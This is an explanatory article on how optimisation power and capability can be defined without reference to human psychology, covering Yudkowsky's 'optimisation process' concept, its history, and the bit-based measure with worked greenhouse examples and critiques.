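# Defining optimisation power and capability without appeal to human psychology

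## The problem and the basic terms

Optimisation power measures how strongly a process pushes the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Capability is broader, covering what a system could achieve over many goals and environments rather than what it did achieve in one. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have used information theory and decision theory to develop both ideas, because they wanted to describe powerful systems without the vocabulary of human psychology. Their basic term is *optimisation process*, which means anything that reliably pushes the world into a small, highly ranked set of the possible outcomes, whether or not it has a mind. Natural selection is the usual example of an optimisation process without a mind.

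Much of this thinking began with Friendly AI, the name Eliezer Yudkowsky used from about 2000 for a self-improving AI that would be reliably good for humanity, and for the programme to build one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) based the term on how such a system behaves towards people, and explicitly not on any copy of the human instincts for friendship.

### Why the ordinary words mislead

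The everyday words for describing a powerful system, such as "intelligent", "goal" and "trying", are hard to use without picturing a person, and very little is needed to prompt that picture. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched an animation of triangles and circles and described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss this alongside the ELIZA effect, the tendency of users to read understanding and empathy into a simple early chatbot. In both cases the impression came from the observer, so it is poor evidence about the thing observed.

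Experts also describe AI systems in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examined 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024. They used a small language model to test whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it", and counted an abstract if at least one sentence passed. Among abstracts on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, the share that passed rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% by December 2024. Because one sentence was enough and the test detects wording rather than belief, these figures don't show that half the field thinks its models are people. Ibrahim and Cheng also grant that human comparisons have been productive for research.

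Picturing a machine as a person causes trouble when people use the picture to predict what the machine will do, because they expect it to have a person's motives. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall the pulp magazine covers on which insect-like aliens carry off beautiful women. They suppose that the illustrators put themselves in the alien's place and kept their own tastes. For the same reason, they reject the argument that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, although it would support their own view that advanced AI is dangerous. The habit made sense for our ancestors, because the only serious rivals whose minds they had to predict were other humans, and imagining oneself in another's place works well enough when the two minds are similar.

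A second error is to assume that a machine without human qualities can't match human abilities. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him, and said that no program would have intuition or imagination. In 1996 an early version of IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way that struck him as "extremely human", and in 1997 Deep Blue beat him in a match. It had no passion for chess and only a crude way of judging a single position, but it found strong moves by looking very far ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares call this error mechanomorphism, and they trace both it and the first error to the assumption that any working mind must work like a human's.

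A person has a conscience, or at least second thoughts. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes someone who imagines a mind doing something, thinks of reasons against doing it, and concludes that no such mind could exist. But those reasons are the person's own, and nothing guarantees that the machine has a conscience, or any other part, that would respond to them.

Replacing "intelligent" with "good at achieving goals" does not fully remove the appeal to human psychology. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky calls a goal a mentalistic object because imagining a goal means imagining somebody who wants it. People then ask whether the system has the wisdom to judge between its goals, or will realise that its programmers meant something else. He found that such remarks stopped making sense once he pictured a process that merely squeezes the future into a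 narrow region of possible outcomes. The problem is clearer with "deception". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that a system deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. A researcher who writes "the model deceived the user" because of a false output is therefore making a claim about the model's internal state without having tested it.

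### What a replacement has to do

A definition free of psychology should apply in the same way to a person, a chess program and natural selection. It should let an observer establish what happened in the world before asking what, if anything, happened inside the system. It also has to treat the direction in which the system pushes the world as a separate input. A definition that favoured good outcomes would bring human tastes back in. A process that pushes the world towards something dreadful therefore has to score as high as one that pushes it equally far towards something good.

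The description should also help with prediction. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, compares Deep Blue with a billiard table. Deep Blue's opponent can predict the winner far more easily than Deep Blue's moves. With a billiard shot, one normally has to follow the collisions to predict where the balls will end up.

These definitions deliberately leave open whether a system is conscious or "really" intelligent. *Optimization* argues that the concept of a powerful optimisation process is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. It is sufficient only if the ranking of outcomes is specified along with the strength, since strength alone does not distinguish harm from benefit. If an AI outputs a series of actions that kills everyone, the harm is the same whether the AI is really intelligent or merely mechanical. Doubts about whether an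 AI is really intelligent can therefore give false reassurance, which is why Davis, Grognor and greenrd, in *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, suggest that phrase as an occasional substitute for "superintelligence".

### Whether, how much, how generally

People who call a system powerful tend to conflate three questions: whether it is optimising at all, how strongly it optimised in a given case, and what it could achieve in general.

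A greenhouse has three vents. Overnight the wind blows each vent open or shut with equal chance, independently of the other two, so the eight possible arrangements are equally likely at dawn. The gardener ranks them from 1, the worst for her plants, to 8, the best. Arrangements 7 and 8 differ only in the third vent, and so do arrangements 1 and 2. She then installs a controller that holds the first two vents in the positions that 7 and 8 share, while the wind still moves the third.

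The controller counts as optimising if it moves the greenhouse up the ranking. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines optimisation this way, as a system's state moving up an ordering, and argues that measuring the amount is a separate matter. The commenter draws a comparison with length, which objects have and which can be measured, though nobody would define an object as a thing that has length. On its own the definition is broad, since a ball rolling downhill satisfies it if lower counts as better.

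Optimisation power describes how strongly the controller optimised on a particular night. Ending at arrangement 8 shows stronger optimisation than ending at arrangement 5, and stronger still if the wind would rarely have left the vents there. The measure in bits expresses that improbability as a number.

Whether a controller is general depends on how it would perform on nights and in greenhouses it never encountered. If the gardener's ranking were reversed, the same controller with the same wiring would deliver the two worst arrangements every time. Deep Blue outplayed the world chess champion but could do nothing except play chess. Yudkowsky also distinguished skill in one domain from general intelligence in the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). When a reader objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things, he replied that he did not directly equate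 intelligence with some number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

Confusing the last two questions leads people to overestimate or underestimate capability. An excellent result in one setting is only weak evidence of general capability, and a small effect is only weak evidence against it. For example, on a night when the wind would have left the vents at arrangement 8 anyway, even the best controller would make no difference.

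### Outcomes, orderings and utilities

An *outcome* is one of the ways the world, or the part of it under study, could turn out. Somebody has to choose which differences count as separate outcomes. "Arrangement 8" covers an enormous number of physical states, which differ in the positions of leaves and air currents. Including whether the greenhouse door is open or shut would double the list from eight outcomes to sixteen.

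A *preference ordering* ranks the outcomes from worse to better but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. *Order-theoretic optimization* gives the two key properties: of any two different outcomes, one ranks higher, and the ranking is transitive, so if 8 ranks above 5 and 5 above 2, then 8 ranks above 2. (Yudkowsky's version also allows ties.) Despite the word "preference", an ordering need not belong to a mind, or to the system that does the pushing. For example, the ordering of vent arrangements belongs to the gardener, and the controller, which has only wires, has no ordering of its own.

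Transitivity can fail in nature. *Optimization* mentions gene variants that beat one another in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A, and concludes that one cannot interpret such a system as optimising while it cycles. A reader of the essay offered a good reply. A sensible prisoner who is offered a choice of food, water or a book every few hours will not pick the same thing each time. His preferences are consistent, but the list of outcomes is too coarse to show this because it leaves out what he has already had.

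An ordering is not enough for choices that involve chance. Suppose the gardener can have arrangement 7 for certain, or an even gamble between 8 and 1. The ranking of 8 above 7 and 7 above 1 does not settle which she should take. A *utility function* settles it by giving each outcome a number, chosen so that the better gamble has the higher *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. If arrangements 1, 7 and 8 have utilities 0, 90 and 100, the certain outcome is better, with an expected utility of 90 against the gamble's 50. If the utilities are 0, 10 and 100, the ordering is the same but the gamble is better, at 50 to 10.

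These utilities have no natural zero or unit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem determines this function only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, since neither change affects the choices it represents. For example, doubling the utilities 0, 90 and 100 and adding 30 gives 30, 210 and 230. The gamble is then worth 130 and the certain outcome 210, so the gardener still takes the certain outcome.

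So it is meaningless to call arrangement 8 "11% better" than arrangement 7, since the figure would be about 10% on the second scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales, with the step from 7 to 8 being one ninth of the step from 1 to 7 (10 out of 90, or 20 out of 180). Likewise, 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, but a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that only these ratios are real, and that any measure of optimisation that changes when someone rescales the utilities is very questionable.

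People disagree about whether optimisation requires utilities. The commenter who offered the comparison with length holds that an ordering is enough, and that only agents need utilities, because they have to choose among actions with uncertain results. On this view, natural selection does not make such choices; mutations arise and some of the carriers die. Others in the same discussion doubted that the distinction is so sharp.

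### Bits, entropy and KL divergence

A *probability distribution* gives every outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. In the greenhouse, the wind alone gives each arrangement a probability of 1/8. This is the *baseline distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimiser were absent or did nothing special.

The *bit* is the unit of improbability. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, which is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach p. An event of probability 1/2 carries one bit, one of probability 1/8 carries three, and one of probability 1/1024 carries ten. Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits of independent events add. If three vents are set independently, and each has probability 1/2 of being in a given position, then each vent's position carries one bit and the three together carry three.

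*Entropy* is the average number of bits over a whole distribution, and so a measure of how spread out it is:

H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x. With the wind alone, the entropy is 3 bits. With the controller in place, only arrangements 7 and 8 remain, each with probability 1/2, so the entropy falls to 1 bit. This remaining bit comes from the one vent the wind still moves.

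*KL divergence*, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far a distribution p lies from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

We can read the divergence as the average extra surprise, in bits, of an observer who expects q when p is the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With the controller's distribution as p and the baseline as q, each of the two arrangements that still occur has gone from probability 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four, so the divergence is 2 bits. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because an observer who expects the controller's distribution will then meet arrangements he took to be impossible.

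Now suppose the installer crosses the wires, and the controller holds the first two vents in the positions that arrangements 1 and 2 share.

| | Probability of 1 and 2 | Probability of 3 to 6 | Probability of 7 and 8 | Entropy | KL divergence from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind alone (baseline) | 1/8 each | 1/8 each | 1/8 each | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Controller, correct wiring | 0 | 0 | 1/2 each | 1 bit | 2 bits |
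| Controller, crossed wires | 1/2 each | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The last two rows have the same entropy and the same divergence, though one controller serves the gardener and the other ruins her plants. Both quantities reflect a narrowing of the range of outcomes, but neither depends on how the outcomes are ranked. A measure of optimisation therefore needs the ranking as a separate input.

### Policies

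A *policy* is a rule that fixes what a system does after each possible history of observations. Suppose the controller can set its two vents in four ways and has a thermometer that reads either "warm" or "cold" at dusk. There are then 4 × 4 = 16 possible policies, four of which ignore the thermometer. If the controller also gets a reading at midnight and can reset the vents then, there are six possible histories (two at dusk, four at midnight) and 4⁶ = 4,096 policies.

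Having a policy does not require deliberation. A lookup table has a policy in the same sense as a grandmaster does, and two systems with the same policy behave alike however different they are inside. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over outcomes, so the same policy can yield a different distribution in another environment. For example, a greenhouse controller that opens the vents whenever the dusk reading is warm will do well in a hot climate but will kill the plants where warm evenings come before frost.

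## How Friendly AI research came to speak of optimisation processes

Friendly AI researchers began using the term "optimisation process" some time between 2002 and 2004. Yudkowsky gives the fullest account of why in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, which he wrote from memory in 2008. He warned that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year" they happened, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. A reader then commented that most of it had happened about a year earlier. Yudkowsky's texts and mailing-list messages from those years suggest a more gradual change than the sudden insight he remembered.

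### Goals in the 2001 text

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists" and tried to work out which features of human thought an AI need not share. His longest example is retaliation. A person who is punched on the nose is ready to punch back before thinking. A young AI without that instinct might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To think of retaliating, it would first have to work out that the attacker meant to do damage, and then that they were something like chess opponents. Even then, hitting the attacker would not be an obvious solution.

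He replaced instincts with a goal system, in which an event is desirable because of what it will probably lead to. In his worked example, taking an action has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to the action inherits 83% of that difference, or 12.29. Beliefs matter as much as goals. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

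This removed the human emotions, but he still had to explain what a goal was, and he did so in two ways. Goal-oriented *behaviour* steers the world towards a describable set of states. A thermostat that turns on the cooling at 74 °F and the heating at 72 °F steers a room towards 73 °F in this sense, although an enormous number of physical states fit that description. On a very hot day the room may pass 75 °F, but it will still be closer to 73 °F than without the thermostat. Later measures of optimisation also rely on a small set of outcomes and a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

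A *goal*, however, was "a piece of mental imagery present within an intelligent mind". By that definition a thermostat has goal-oriented behaviour but no goal. Yudkowsky expected any real AI to have goals of this mental kind, with one image of the world as it is and another of the world as desired. So although the 2001 text describes thermostats physically, it describes AIs psychologically, as in the retaliation example, where the AI stands there after being punched and thinks "Hm."

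He did suggest how an observer could recognise goal-oriented behaviour from outside. Suppose an adding machine wanders among numbers, meets 62 and adds 5. This proves little, since it may add 5 to everything. If it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, the observer can guess that it is steering towards 67, because different actions in different circumstances lead to the same result, and can predict that it will add 3 to 64. If the machine instead adds 8 to 61, the guess fails, and the machine probably has a separate reflex for each number and has not acquired the right one for 61.

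### Natural selection

In 2001 Yudkowsky described a blob of chemistry inside a membrane to show how natural selection gets results without a mind. The blob works best at 80 °F. A cosmic ray alters one blob so that its membrane pulses and it swims, in no particular direction. Yudkowsky denied that the blob itself showed goal-oriented behaviour, because it could just as easily swim into a volcanic vent as away from one. But swimmers reach water where other blobs have not used up the nutrients, and in time there are millions of them. Although the first swimmer arose by accident, their spread was not accidental, because any mutation that carried blobs out of the crowd would have spread, including one for a shape that caught the current. Individual blobs do not steer until a later mutation makes them turn away from water above 83 °F.

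The same reasoning answers an objection that Yudkowsky discusses in *Optimization*. When he told popular audiences that optimisation produces very improbable things, somebody would often reply that creationists say the same about rabbits. He agreed that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. But creationists overlook selection, which keeps useful mutations far more often than chance would and builds on them over billions of years.

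An essay in the online collection Read the Sequences treats intelligence and natural selection as special cases of optimisation, both of which hit very small targets in a large search space. It describes natural selection as having an "implicit" preference for more efficient replicators.

In a mailing list argument in January 2004, Yudkowsky listed the conditions that selection needs to have this effect. Resources must be limited, and frequent death must free them. Competitors must differ substantially in heritable traits and in reproductive success, the two must be correlated, and all this must continue for many generations. None of these conditions involves a mind. Metzger (2004) replied in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence* that the list was too strict, because slight advantages compound and breeders have transformed animals within about a dozen generations.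 His message also quotes Yudkowsky calling intelligence "a vastly faster optimization process". By then Yudkowsky was treating natural selection and intelligence as the same kind of process, running at different speeds.

One reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* objected to calling natural selection blind, since intelligent agents had made many of the choices that shaped humanity. This is a fair point about the agents, as an animal choosing a mate may look ahead. But it is not aiming at the species its descendants will become, so the process as a whole still has no plan.

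### The human mind as a starting point

If natural selection could steer without a mind, an AI might be able to steer without a humanlike one. Yudkowsky was slow to draw that conclusion. On 21 April 2002, in a message headed *PAPER*, he announced the draft of a long chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). It divided intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He based the discussion on the evolutionary psychology of John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. The printed version (Yudkowsky, 2007) keeps these levels and has a section on probable differences between humans and AIs.

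Emil Gilliam, who read the draft online, pointed out that it portrayed AI much as it portrayed human intelligence. Yudkowsky had described levels of organisation in human thinking and proposed no others for a machine. Gilliam asked whether Yudkowsky was staying too close to the human design. Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design". He replied that it was probably too difficult for human engineers, even if it was possible in theory, because they would not understand something so alien while building it.

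By 2008 he regarded this reply as an excuse. He argued that people who understand how something works can usually rebuild it in almost any shape, and that only someone who does not understand flight supposes a flying machine needs feathers. This is a good explanation of why he had stayed with the human design, but it doesn't show that an alien design would be easy to build. A commenter asked whether he now had a feasible one.

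The 2008 essay describes Yudkowsky in 2002 as stuck with a dichotomy between natural selection, which was blind and tried everything out in reality, and intelligence, which looked ahead and tried things out in simulation. But *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message from September of that year, already describes what the two have in common. It defines "nonaccidental achievement", for any physical process, as nonaccidental development towards a goal state that recurs across several classes of physical system. Successful reproduction recurs in this way among very different organisms and explains much of their complexity, whereas nothing comparable explains the behaviour of stars. The message then defines intelligence as the class of systems that produce such achievements by using an internal model of reality.

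The message also connects the two through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Genes that served past organisms well become more common in the next generation, much as a reasoner gives more weight to a hypothesis that has predicted well. The message's definition of achievement is its weak point, because it relies on the words "goal state" and "nonaccidental" and gives no way to measure how far from accidental a result is. Yudkowsky had not yet settled on the phrase "optimisation process", which does not appear in the message.

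### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky recalled that he finally gave up his attachment to the human design because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The story needed a device, similar to what he called an *Outcome Pump*, that neither thinks nor evolves. It uses a physical effect that acts across time and allows only a narrow range of outcomes. If C has to happen, then so do the earlier events B, which causes C, and A, which leads to B.

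Suppose the gardener with the three vents sets such a pump to arrangement 8. Every course of events that ends in another arrangement becomes impossible, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. For any course of events h that ends in the chosen outcome C,

P(h | C) = P(h) / P(C)

The wind alone gives arrangement 8 a probability of 1/8, so every course of events that leads there becomes eight times as likely. A machine that rewound time and reran the night until the vents stood at 8 would have the same effect.

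Now suppose arrangement 8 requires the third vent to be open at dawn, that only a strong gust can open it, and that the gust will come only if a storm turns inland in the evening. With the pump on, the storm turns inland. The pump has only a setting and a physical effect. It has no model of the weather and no plan, and it doesn't try out variants and build on the successful ones, as natural selection does. To the gardener, though, it looks as if somebody had planned the night backwards from the result.

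When Yudkowsky had only two cases, intelligence and natural selection, he treated them as opposites. The Outcome Pump didn't fit anywhere between them, because it had neither the foresight of intelligence nor the mutation and inheritance of natural selection. All three had a similar effect on the world, and he generalised from this to the notion of a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

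The third case is fictional, but this matters little because the case is only meant to show that the concept applies without either familiar mechanism. It can't show that real AIs will be powerful optimisers. One commenter, Roko, objected that his own mind did not work as Yudkowsky described, and that a formalism's simplicity is no reason to build a machine on it. Another commenter, Shane, made the converse of Roko's first point, that not every optimisation process deserves to be called a mind. Yudkowsky accepted that not all minds are good optimisers, and that humans in particular are "hacks".

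### Whether "achieving goals" would have done as well

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already gathered about 70 definitions of intelligence, from psychologists and AI researchers among others. Yudkowsky, who counted 71, noted that many of the AI researchers' definitions mention solving problems or achieving goals. He added that defining intelligence as "squeezing the future" is less obvious than it seems.

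He granted that, in hindsight, achieving goals and squeezing the future amount to the same thing, but the word "goal" still suggested somebody who wants something. Electrons have no goals and solve no problems, yet a system made of electrons may steer the future. The Outcome Pump's setting is a physical condition, and the device has no part that could choose a plan or reconsider the setting. It therefore makes no sense to speak of the Pump having free will or deliberately changing its own goals.

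This test shows that such questions do not arise from optimisation alone, but they can still make sense. A real AI might store a description of its goal and be able to rewrite it. We could then sensibly ask when it would do so, and the answer would depend on how that AI works.

A precise definition can also keep the word "goal" from implying human psychology. Legg and Hutter summarise intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but in their formal measure the goal is just a reward signal from the environment. Shane, the same commenter, saw nothing remarkable in Yudkowsky's discovery, perhaps because he had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms. The new wording is most useful to people who start, as Yudkowsky did, by picturing a mind.

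### "Really Powerful Optimization Process"

The phrase "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" had appeared by May 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed there that a Friendly AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. In a "misleading terminology alert" near the top, he explained that the phrase was more accurate than "Artificial Intelligence" or "superintelligence", though he still used those terms.

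The language of optimisation stayed mixed with the language of minds. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, announced the essay that June and described the planned AI as an "ultrapowerful superintelligent recursively self-improving optimization process". In the same month, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Collective Volition*, called a Friendly AI an optimisation process that "defines itself" as an approximation to humanity's collective volition. Although the term "optimisation process" was new, "defines itself" still suggested a mind with a view of itself. Bill Hibbard, a critic of the plan, also used the phrase, shortened to RPOP, in *SIAI CV critique*. SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked.

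A reader of Yudkowsky's *Optimization* pointed out that how good a car somebody can build depends on the surrounding economy and on what others have already discovered. Yudkowsky replied that this was partly why he spoke of "processes" rather than "optimisers". A nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science as well as its builders, and natural selection has no separate optimiser.

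Zack M. Davis later created an entry for the phrase on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site for Yudkowsky's essays. In the earlier wording, Davis and colleagues wrote that an AI without human qualities or sentience "isn't a successor-species to humanity, or a God to rule us all" but "simply a very powerful device" that can drastically affect the future in precise ways. Their revision omits the references to a successor species and a God, and claims only that such an AI "could theoretically still be" a very powerful device.

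A definition based on effects leaves open what else a system is, so it cannot rule out that a powerful optimiser is also humanity's successor. Calling a proposed AI a "really powerful optimisation process" can also mislead, because it assumes that the AI would push the outside world strongly in some direction, which its designers would have to show separately.

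## Measuring optimisation in bits by ranking outcomes

In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how strongly a process pushes the world, and he set it out more fully a few weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The method is to find how small a share of the possible outcomes would have been at least as good as the actual one. This requires a preference ordering and a *measure*, which in mathematics is a rule that gives every set of outcomes a size. The result is called the score below, to avoid using "measure" in two senses.

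### The calculation

Start with the outcome that occurred, x. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, including x itself, and add up their sizes. Divide by the size of the whole set of outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂( μ(outcomes ranked at least as high as x) / μ(all outcomes) )

Here μ is the measure. If there are finitely many outcomes and no reason to treat them differently, μ can simply count them.

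Suppose the greenhouse ends the night at arrangement 7, the second best of eight. Two of the eight arrangements, 7 and 8, are at least as good, so the score is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Arrangement 8 scores 3 bits and arrangement 5 scores 1. Arrangement 1 scores 0, because all eight arrangements are at least as good as the worst one.

Unlike entropy and KL divergence, the score distinguishes the correctly wired controller from the one with crossed wires. The crossed wires produce arrangements 1 and 2, which score 0 and 0.19 bits but would score 3 and 2 bits if the ranking were reversed.

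The list of outcomes also limits the score, so with eight equally weighted arrangements no controller can score more than 3 bits. If the gardener doesn't mind whether she gets 7 or 8, the maximum drops to 2 bits, because two of the eight arrangements then tie for best.

A score of 20 bits corresponds to a target of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the products of real optimisation are far more improbable than that. Shuffling the letters of a book a trillion times, which corresponds to about 40 bits, would still almost certainly not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. An outcome can score highly without being the best possible. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which scores highly even though some possible cars are faster and safer, because almost no other arrangement of the same atoms is a car.

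*Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the probability of outcomes under a baseline distribution instead of counting them, so a score of 2 bits means that the baseline probability of doing at least this well was 1/4. The greenhouse scores stay the same, because the wind makes all eight arrangements equally likely. But if the wind left the vents in arrangement 7 or 8 on nine nights out of ten, arrangement 7 would score only 0.15 bits. Choosing the right baseline is difficult.

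### Allowing for luck

The formula scores outcomes, which depend partly on luck. A lottery winner scores highly even if buying the ticket was a bad bet. On a night when the greenhouse ends at arrangement 8, the controller scores 3 bits, although it set only two of the vents and the wind happened to set the third correctly.

One remedy is to average, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does when it defines an action's optimisation power as its expected score over the outcomes it might produce. The controller leaves the greenhouse at 7 or 8 with equal probability, so its expected score is 2.5 bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* reached the same idea by imagining a machine that solves an eight-state puzzle. If three runs score 2, 2 and 3 bits, the total of 7 is a poor measure of the machine's power, because more runs would have raised it. The mean of 7/3 is better, but the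 three runs may have been unlucky. The commenter therefore proposed using the expected score for the machine's power and keeping the original score for what it did on one occasion.

Scores are never negative, so even the wind alone averages about 1.09 bits over the eight arrangements. The baseline for the controller's 2.5 bits is therefore about 1.09 bits, not zero.

Yudkowsky had a different variant, which scores a plan by the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high. Suppose the controller can hold its two vents in four ways. The best plan is to hold them in the positions that 7 and 8 share, so that plan scores −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits, wherever the wind leaves the third vent.

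Here the ranking alone identifies the best plan, because both of its possible results beat every alternative. Usually the observer also needs a utility function and probabilities, and a system that knows more than the observer may have better probabilities. If the gardener expects a cold night and the controller opens the vents beforehand, she will give its plan a low score, even if the controller had good reason to expect warmth. *Optimization* suggests that the observer can notice such a mistake when the system keeps achieving a higher average utility than the observer expected from its plans.

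### A standard to aim at

Nobody can list all the plans open to a company or all the ways a century could go, and Yudkowsky accepted that people will seldom be able to calculate exact scores outside small, formal problems. He compared the score to Bayesian updating over every possible hypothesis, which is also impossible to carry out but describes what practical methods of reasoning are meant to approximate. He thought the score likewise gives a "gold standard" for judging cleverer and more practical algorithms.

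*Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) calls his description informal and looks for ways to formalise it. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) says that neither his essay nor Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* formally defines the term. This criticism is a little harsh on the essay, since the formula gives an exact number once someone supplies an ordering and a measure. But the essay gives no general rule for choosing the measure, and the choice can greatly change the score.

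### How the outcomes are divided

Suppose somebody lists arrangement 8 as five outcomes, one for each of five identical flowerpots that could stand nearest the door. The gardener doesn't care which pot it is. Six of the twelve outcomes are now at least as good as arrangement 7, counting 7 itself and the five versions of 8. That is half, so arrangement 7 now scores 1 bit instead of 2, although nothing in the greenhouse has changed.

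Other ways of dividing the outcomes move the score in either direction:

| How the outcomes are listed | Total | At least as good as arrangement 7 | Score of arrangement 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight arrangements | 8 | 2 | 2 bits |
| Arrangement 8 split into five | 12 | 6 | 1 bit |
| Arrangement 1 split into five | 12 | 2 | 2.58 bits |
| Arrangements 1 to 6 merged into one | 3 | 2 | 0.58 bits |

Using probabilities instead of counts solves this problem. If the wind produces arrangement 8 with probability 1/8, each of its five versions has probability 1/40. The probability of doing at least as well as arrangement 7 is 1/8 + 5/40, which is still 1/4, so the score returns to 2 bits. The problem therefore came from counting outcomes, not from the formula. But this solution requires something like the wind to supply the probabilities, and many problems have nothing comparable.

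The same difficulty arises when the space of possible answers grows. A machine that has to print a whole number and ranks smaller numbers higher will print 0. If its printer is limited to ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the machine scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66 bits for the same obvious answer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the more realistic example of searching for a program that compresses the human genome. Searching among programs smaller than ten gigabytes is probably no harder than searching among those smaller than one gigabyte, since a sensible search starts with the short ones. Yet if every program counts equally, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution.

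An infinite list of outcomes can make the score useless. Suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers and larger ones are better. Whatever number a system reaches, even a trillion, only finitely many are worse. As we count further along the list, the share of outcomes at least as good approaches 1, so the score approaches zero. A probability distribution would again give sensible scores, but no distribution can make all whole numbers equally likely, so somebody has to decide which ones to favour.

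### The score as evidence

Yudkowsky also read the score as a measure of how surprising a result at least this good would be to somebody who believed no optimiser was present. He concluded that a highly optimised result is strong evidence for an optimiser.

One commenter objected that this repeats a well-known mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. It is a *tail probability*, because it includes all the more extreme results that didn't happen. The score is also based on a tail probability, but the strength of evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the actual result is with an optimiser and without one.

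The commenter imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though its tail probability of only 1/1024, taken alone, looks like good evidence for one.

In the greenhouse, arrangement 7 has probability 1/2 with the controller and 1/8 without it, a likelihood ratio of 4. Arrangement 8 has the same ratio, so the two are equally good evidence for the controller, even though arrangement 7 scores 2 bits and arrangement 8 scores 3.

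The objector granted that Yudkowsky's reading works if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose there are enough outcomes for scores to vary almost continuously. Without an optimiser, the probability of a score between b and b + 1 bits is 2⁻ᵇ − 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺¹⁾ = 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺¹⁾. If an optimiser's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 64 bits, each one-bit interval has a probability of 1/64. The likelihood ratio in favour of an optimiser is then 2ᵇ⁺¹/64. A score between 10 and 11 bits favours an optimiser by 32 to 1, while a score between 2 and 3 bits counts against one by 8 to 1. Each further bit doubles the ratio, so under this assumption a higher score is stronger evidence of an optimiser.

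The assumption is strong, because real optimisers rarely spread their results so evenly. The objection is therefore sound when the score is used as evidence for an optimiser, but it doesn't affect the score as a measure of how high a result ranks. An observer who doesn't know the goal has a further difficulty, because they must use some of the evidence to infer it.

### Armstrong's objections

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, published two critiques in 2012. In *How to measure optimisation power*, he began with a wiki's explanation that a 20-bit solution would take a million random tries to match, and asked what counts as a random try. The natural answer is a draw from the chosen measure. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the solution, it takes a million draws on average. But this still doesn't settle where the measure comes from.

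He also objected that the score reflects how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. He wrote that such an AI "is not one to fear".

Several readers thought this was a strength of the measure. One replied that in such a case the universe doesn't allow much improvement in that direction. Another imagined an AI trying to maximise its chance of success at some task, where half of all solutions already give a chance of at least 99%. Finding one of these takes one bit, and another hundred bits can add at most one percentage point, because the problem is easy to solve almost perfectly and not because the AI is weak.

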